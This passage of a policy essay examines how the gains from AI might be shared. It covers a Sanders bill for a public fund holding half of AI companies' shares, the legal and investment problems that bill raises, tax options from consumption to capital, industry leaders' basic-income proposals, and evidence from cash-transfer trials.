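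The companies could have other reasons to give away a small stake. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Other countries cannot easily ask for shares in American companies and would usually have to buy them. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has called for a national wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the country's capital. The British government launched a much narrower fund in 2026, with £500 million to invest in domestic AI start-ups, or about £7 per resident. Unlike the shares in Sanders's bill, this fund puts public money at risk. The United States also took that risk when it acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion.

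### Ownership as a check on power

If the only aim were to share money, the government might not need votes in the companies, or even shares. The philosophical case for collective ownership is stronger when it is about who has power over AI. While AI remains privately owned, shareholders and managers decide what to build. Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that citizens can then only react to the companies' most important decisions or try to limit them.

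That may be acceptable in most industries, where a government can tax and regulate companies that misbehave. But a few AI companies could become rich and indispensable enough to control the governments that are supposed to restrain them. A country that waited until then might no longer be able to pass an effective tax or safety law. Furendal finds the case for going beyond regulation most compelling when private ownership threatens to concentrate enough power to endanger democratic institutions. This argument does not depend on who created the training data or whether the profits are a windfall.

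However, public ownership moves power to the state, which already has the police and the army. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state is not democratic. Even in a democracy, a president who influenced the commission could use its votes to reward friendly companies or demand surveillance tools. To prevent this, the bill gives commissioners five-year terms and lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But a party that controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress could still choose every commissioner.

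A fund without votes would avoid much of this danger, but it would do little about the power of the companies' owners. The votes could instead be split among several independent funds, or citizens could choose who votes their share. No single official could then direct every company, although most citizens would probably pay little attention to how their votes were used. But *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

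The public could also own AI without taking anyone's shares. Furendal gives the example of the Apollo programme and suggests publicly funded research, prizes for inventions that everyone may then use, and a public AI service at a fixed price. A public model would give people an alternative to the private ones, but it would be expensive. Google's Transformer, the 2017 model on which today's language models are based, cost about $900 to train, while Google's leading model of 2023 cost around $190 million. That helps explain why, in 2023, industry released 108 foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, and universities only 28.

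### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they do, and it also decides whether their products are safe enough to release. If a six-month delay for safety tests cut the companies' value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 a person. Officials might be reluctant to order the delay, and they might also favour companies in the fund over rivals outside it.

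This conflict already exists to some extent, because the government collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. A large shareholding would make it bigger and more visible, especially if voters received a cheque every year. But a commission with half the votes could insist on safety tests that a regulator had no legal power to order.

The July talks show that a government could also use its power over a company to obtain shares. While the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI, it had asked the company to limit the release of its next model to government-approved partners. A company in that position might offer shares in the hope of easier treatment, and a government could delay products until it received shares.

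### Would the courts allow it?

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of raisin growers whom the government had told to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. A requirement to hand over half of a company's shares looks quite similar.

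Supporters could answer that the bill imposes a tax and nobody has to hand over shares they already own. But the Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population. That would be almost impossible for a tax on a few companies. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, which is exempt from this requirement, but calling it that would not make it one. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether Congress may tax people on the value of what they own.

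Companies that agreed to give up 5% would have much less to complain about in court, at least if the government had not forced them to agree.

### A charge on new investment

Sanders's office describes the transfer as a one-time tax, but under the bill, whenever a company issued new shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. This would keep the fund's stake at 50% and make raising money very expensive.

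Suppose the fund and Alder's private owners each hold $500 billion of Alder's shares after the first transfer. Alder now wants to raise $100 billion from new investors for a data centre. The new investors want shares worth $100 billion in return, and the fund must get the same number of shares as they do. The table shows what everyone would own afterwards.

| What the data centre is worth | The fund | New investors | Existing private owners |
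|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $550 billion | $100 billion | $450 billion |
| $150 billion | $575 billion | $100 billion | $475 billion |
| $200 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |

If the data centre is worth $150 billion, it is a good investment for the country, but Alder's existing private owners lose $25 billion by building it this way. They break even only when it is worth twice what it cost. Alder could avoid the charge by borrowing, but more debt would make it more likely to fail in a crash. The problem would disappear if the fund paid for its new shares, but the public would then have to risk its own money.

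Under the $200 million threshold, a start-up with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its shares. The owners of a start-up near the threshold might sell it or hold back its growth to stay below. Investors in new companies would also expect to bear all of the earlier losses but keep only half of any great success. A much higher threshold, with a share that rose gradually, would do less damage.

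Some companies might try to leave the country. The bill would still treat an AI company as American after a foreign takeover if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, unless it did substantial business in its new home country. It would do the same for a company still run mainly from the United States with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. These rules would make it hard to avoid the bill by moving the headquarters on paper, but an engineer could still start the next company in London or Singapore.

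The bill's basic definition is not limited to American companies, which creates a further difficulty. On its face, it covers TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced AI chips. The United States would struggle to make TSMC issue half of its shares to an American fund, and Taiwan would object.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but Sanders has recently focused on a different bill. In early December he called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that he plans to bring back the ban in the new Congress.

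The fund bill will also lapse when the present Congress ends, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. He is due to lead the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. But tax bills go through other committees, and the bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump has welcomed the idea of public stakes, though nothing suggests he would accept 50%.

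Public opinion has turned against parts of the industry. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Those answers suggest support for stricter rules, but people who fear AI do not necessarily want the government to own half of the companies that build it.

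Sanders's two bills could also undermine each other. A pause on advanced AI would probably reduce the companies' value and therefore the fund's payments. If the public already relied on those payments, a future Congress might find it harder to vote for a pause. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI announced a grant to compare public wealth funds with other ways of sharing ownership, namely employee ownership, pension funds and direct investment by citizens. Results are due in 2027.

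## Should the gains be taxed and paid out as income?

A public fund could own half of an AI company for years and receive almost no cash, whereas taxes on the wider economy bring in money every year. A government could share that money out equally as a universal basic income. But giving every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the country's output. All of NVIDIA's profit, at its latest quarterly rate, would cover about $64 a month per person. For now, a basic income would have to be funded mostly by taxes on the rest of the economy. Taxes aimed at AI could raise much more if AI comes to produce most of the country's income.

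### What a government could tax

| Tax on | Who pays first | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Shareholders of profitable companies | Investment, unless it falls only on rent | Reporting the profit in another country |
| Capital income | People with dividends, interest or capital gains | Saving | Moving money abroad, or never selling |
| Wealth | Owners of large fortunes | Saving and building up companies | Undervaluing private firms, or emigrating |
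| Robots | Firms that use them | Automation | Calling the machine something else |
| Compute | Owners of chips and data centres | Building data centres | Building them abroad |
| Tokens, the units of text a model processes | AI companies or their customers | Using AI | Running a downloaded model on private computers |
| Energy | Heavy users of electricity | Data centres and factories, as well as waste | Moving abroad |
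| Land | Landowners | Almost nothing, if buildings are exempt | Disputing the valuation |
| Consumption | Everyone who buys things | Buying things instead of making or doing them at home | Buying abroad or off the books |

Economists worry a lot about taxing the ordinary return on savings. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 40% tax on the return cuts the growth to 3% a year, which leaves the saver with $243, or 44% less. But a 25% tax on consumption takes a fifth of what the saver can buy whether they spend now or in 30 years, so it gives them no reason to spend sooner.

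A wealth tax of 2% takes 40% of a 5% return but less than 7% of a 30% return, so it is lightest on the people whose investments do best. It can also fall on people with no cash. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of shares would owe $400 million a year, even before being allowed to sell any. A capital gains tax avoids this problem because it is due only when the owner sells. But in the United States, an owner who never sells doesn't owe the tax, and the heirs don't owe it on gains made before the owner's death.

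Land and energy are harder to hide, since land cannot move and meters already record electricity. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Even if the government took all of that, it could fund less than half of the $1,000 a month.

### Who pays matters as much as who receives

Suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 a year and a landlord earns $100,000. If each receives another $10,000 from outside, the gap between them is still $80,000. This is why Growiec and colleagues conclude that an equal payment alone doesn't change the variance of incomes, which measures how far incomes are from the average in dollars. The payment does narrow the gap in relative terms, because it raises the cleaner's income by half and the landlord's by a tenth.

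The dollar gap shrinks once the two of them have to fund the payments. It falls to about $66,700 with a flat tax on both incomes, or to $60,000 if the landlord pays the whole $20,000.

Growiec and colleagues compare taxes using a model in which chips and robots eventually earn nearly all income. Early on, a token tax, which is charged on the use of AI software, could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because so few people own the AI companies. But after full automation, AI software earns a shrinking share of income, so the token tax collects less and less. A tax on chips and robots keeps its base because they remain scarce.

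The payment also has to grow with capital income. Suppose capital income averages $40,000 a person and the government pays everyone $12,000 of it. If capital income then grows by 10% a year and the payment stays the same, the payment will fall from 30% of capital income to less than 5% in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to total capital income. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

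*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes that governments cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. The permits work much like a tax on capital but are harder to evade, because companies pay before they build anything.

### Consumption first, AI's capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption first. They begin with the fact that governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is:

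(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, and less than 10% when they receive 10%.

A consumption tax can raise money even if no one has a job. A steady rate of 25% has the same effect as taking 20% of everyone's wages and existing wealth, because people pay the tax whenever they spend either. If the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, the poor can gain a great deal. For example, if one person buys $20,000 of goods and another buys $200,000, they would pay $5,000 and $50,000 in tax, and each would get $27,500 back.

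According to Korinek and Lockwood, a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all existing American taxes. By the same arithmetic, also paying everyone $1,000 a month would raise it to about 56%. At such high rates, more people would buy things off the books or do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a tax on capital income might then be needed too.

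The proposed token tax would apply only when consumers buy tokens. If businesses also had to pay, the tax would discourage them from using AI to produce other things. Exempting businesses would avoid that inefficiency, but it would leave much of the AI industry's revenue untaxed.

Their advice changes if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all of the income. Little of the money then reaches a shop, so a consumption tax cannot collect it. In this second stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI's capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best rate is:

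τ = 1 − β

Here β is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. If β is 0.96, the government should take about 4% of the capital each year. The rate can be higher if people value extra consumption less when consumption is already growing quickly. In one example with 20% growth, the rate is about 11%. Both rates assume that a government can still make the owners, or the AI systems, pay.

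Brookings, the think tank that published *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. It adds that Anthropic had no input into the paper.

### When profits are too small

The third model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, covers the years when people still build AI. The table shows one of its examples, in which AI companies compete, the two groups of workers are the same size, and every worker starts on $50,000. The last two columns show how heavily the government would have to tax the builders to meet each of two goals.

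| AI productivity | Wage of a worker AI replaces | Wage of a worker who builds AI | Tax to restore the first wage to $50,000 | Tax to make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $16,700 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |

A tax meant only to protect the replaced workers' old pay can eventually fall, because the builders become so rich that a smaller share of their pay is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

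If one company has a monopoly in AI, the government can also tax its profit. In the model, this tax distorts nothing as long as the rate is below 100%. A company that keeps 60% of its profit, for example, still does best by making its total profit as large as possible.

But at first the profit is too small to cover workers' losses, because the monopolist earns a small margin on few sales while competition from AI already lowers the wages of everyone it could replace. In the same example, when AI is twice as productive as when it began to replace people, the profit would cover a little over a third of those losses. It would cover all of them only when AI is almost six times as productive.

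### Why the models disagree

Growiec and colleagues find that taxing capital reduces inequality more than taxing consumption does, while Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption as long as people do most of the consuming. They differ mainly because, in Korinek and Lockwood's model, people save less when the government taxes their returns, which makes everyone poorer later. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving decisions out of their model and mostly rank policies by how much they reduce inequality.

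Korinek and Lockwood's proof that everyone can gain from replacing a capital income tax also assumes that each person's productivity stays constant and that anyone can borrow. Those assumptions fit badly with a period in which translators suddenly lose most of their pay. Their argument is therefore a better reason to avoid high taxes on savings than to avoid taxing savings at all.

The models also differ on how long AI companies' profits would be worth taxing. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a monopolist's profits keep growing, because the model has a single seller and no shortage of chips. The Growiec model leaves out market power, so AI software's share of income eventually disappears. If one company kept a monopoly, its profits could remain worth taxing much longer than Growiec and colleagues expect.

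The claim that a profits tax distorts nothing also depends on the AI already existing. The model leaves out the investment needed to build it, which a company might never make if it expected to lose most of the profit from a rare success to tax. Taxing the builders does no harm in the model because everybody works the same hours whatever they are paid. If AI eventually builds itself, there will be no builders to tax.

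### What people in the industry propose

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains the most detailed recent proposals from the head of a leading AI company. Amodei wants governments first to measure job losses better and to slow them. He suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. A translator whose salary fell from $50,000 to $30,000 would get $20,000 a year for as long as the insurance lasted.

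Amodei expects that many people will need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He says taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income, and he mentions giving everyone a capital account. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) notes his earlier warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

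Amodei doesn't specify a tax rate or the size of the payments. A tax on company profits would have cost Anthropic nothing in the third quarter, when it made a loss, but a higher capital gains tax could eventually cost Amodei a lot unless he gave his shares away first. OpenAI has also suggested higher taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the rich and perhaps on lasting profits from AI.

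OpenAI's Sam Altman made a more specific proposal in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Altman estimated that this could give every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

Elon Musk, who expects something better than a basic income, told Britain's prime minister in November 2023 that AI would bring "universal high income" because goods and services would be so plentiful. In *The same firms that have caused mass layoffs*, Robertson counts both Musk and Altman among the technology leaders who support some kind of universal income.

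Musk may be right that machines could make most things cheap. If prices fell by 90%, $12,000 would buy as much as $120,000 does now. But people would still compete for land in popular places, and someone without a wage or capital would still need a source for that $12,000. A government could give everyone a high income more cheaply if goods were plentiful, but it would still have to decide to do so.

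### What happens to work when people get cash

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's yearly dividend affects work by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no fall in the share of Alaskans with a job, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs for others. The dividend is usually only $1,000 or $2,000 a year, too little to live on.

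The largest American trial of a guaranteed income paid much more. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared 1,000 low-income people in two states, randomly chosen to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Not counting these payments, the recipients' income fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group. This was about 18 cents for each extra dollar they received, so they were still much better off.

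OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents who received the payments worked 2.8 fewer hours a week than single parents in the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job, while other recipients showed no statistically significant change. For single parents, a few more hours at home may be a good use of the money. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on how many recipients completed a degree, and their well-being improved only in the first year.

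Altman helped fund the trial. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments came from OpenAI through OpenResearch. Research grants, some of them from the US government, paid for the design and analysis. The fall in work was an inconvenient result for a supporter of basic income, which is some reason to trust it.

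*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), the newest paper from the trial, finds little change in who makes decisions or does the housework. It also finds signs of less violence between partners, but most of these are not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. The team surveyed participants until early 2026, more than two years after the payments stopped. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"* (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues) explains how the team will use the surveys to test whether the effects lasted, but gives no results.

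Other trials have had different results. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. But the project campaigns for such payments, and its evidence includes participants' own accounts as well as randomised trials.

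The evidence from poorer countries is more encouraging. An analysis of 72 cash programmes found that recipients worked more, ate better and had more savings (summarised in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). This makes sense if people had been too poor to buy tools, seed or a bus ticket to a job. These results suggest that a share of AI profits could help the farmer in Malawi a lot, even if she kept working.

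### From a thousand recipients to everyone

None of these trials can show what would happen if most people lived on such payments. A thousand recipients spread over two states are too few to affect local rents or wages. If every tenant in a city received $1,000 a month and nobody built more homes, landlords could raise the rent and keep part of the money. Employers might also have to pay more for unpleasant jobs.

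In a trial, the money also comes from outside, so researchers can't observe how people respond to the taxes that would pay for it. Because recipients know the money will stop after three years, few will give up a career. A permanent payment could reduce work much more, especially once not working became normal.

The trials measure whether people choose to work less when jobs are available. If AI could do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, a fall in work would do little harm to the economy. It would matter more whether people could find purpose and company without jobs, and whether the payments would continue. Trials cannot test either of these while nearly everyone else still goes to work.

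No large country has tried it. In *How basic income became impossible to ignore*, Prochazka (2026) notes that one sovereign state, the Marshall Islands, now pays a recurring income. In late 2025, the Pacific country of about 40,000 people began paying resident citizens roughly $200 every three months. Like Alaska's dividend, the payment goes to nearly everyone but is far too small to replace wages.

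### When the capital can leave

A country that taxes capital heavily may lose it to a country that doesn't. In 2021 about 140 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they report them. But in 2025 the G7 group of rich countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

A consumption tax is much harder to escape this way, because a government collects it where the customer lives. Kenya can tax an AI subscription bought in Nairobi, even if the company has no office or data centre there. But Kenya's own residents might end up paying most of the tax through higher prices. Stronger countries can also object. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

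AI companies' threat to leave a country that taxes them should weaken if land and electricity become the bottleneck for AI. But if many countries had suitable sites, they could still compete by cutting taxes, so a tax agreement between them would be worth more than any one country's tax.

### Living on other people's goodwill

People who live on a payment depend on whoever sets it, and legislators may cut it, as they have in Alaska. Politicians can also use payments to win votes. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, reports that Trump promised every adult a $5,000 dividend if Republicans kept control of Congress. They lost both houses in November.

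Workers today have some protection because other people need them. They can strike or find another employer, and governments depend on the taxes they pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments may become less responsive to citizens once AI replaces their labour and the taxes on it. Some oil-rich monarchies already pay citizens generously out of oil money but give them little say in how the country is run.

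Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet American law raises their pensions automatically with prices, and politicians rarely dare to cut them because pensioners vote. In a working democracy, people living on a basic income would be an even larger group of voters. The greater danger is that the owners of AI become powerful enough to make those votes count for less.

People can also bargain with things other than their labour. Santens reports that residents of a Pennsylvania township rejected a developer's offer of $10,000 per household to accept a data centre. They could refuse because the developer wanted to build where they lived. Someone who had only a monthly payment would have nothing similar to withhold.

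This is a reason to settle the rules early, while employers and governments still need workers. Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that major new taxes have sometimes come late. A law passed now could give everyone a fixed percentage of capital income, with payments that start very small and grow only if AI makes capital's share of income grow. A later government could still repeal the law, but would have to do so openly, whereas it could let a fixed sum lose its value by doing nothing.
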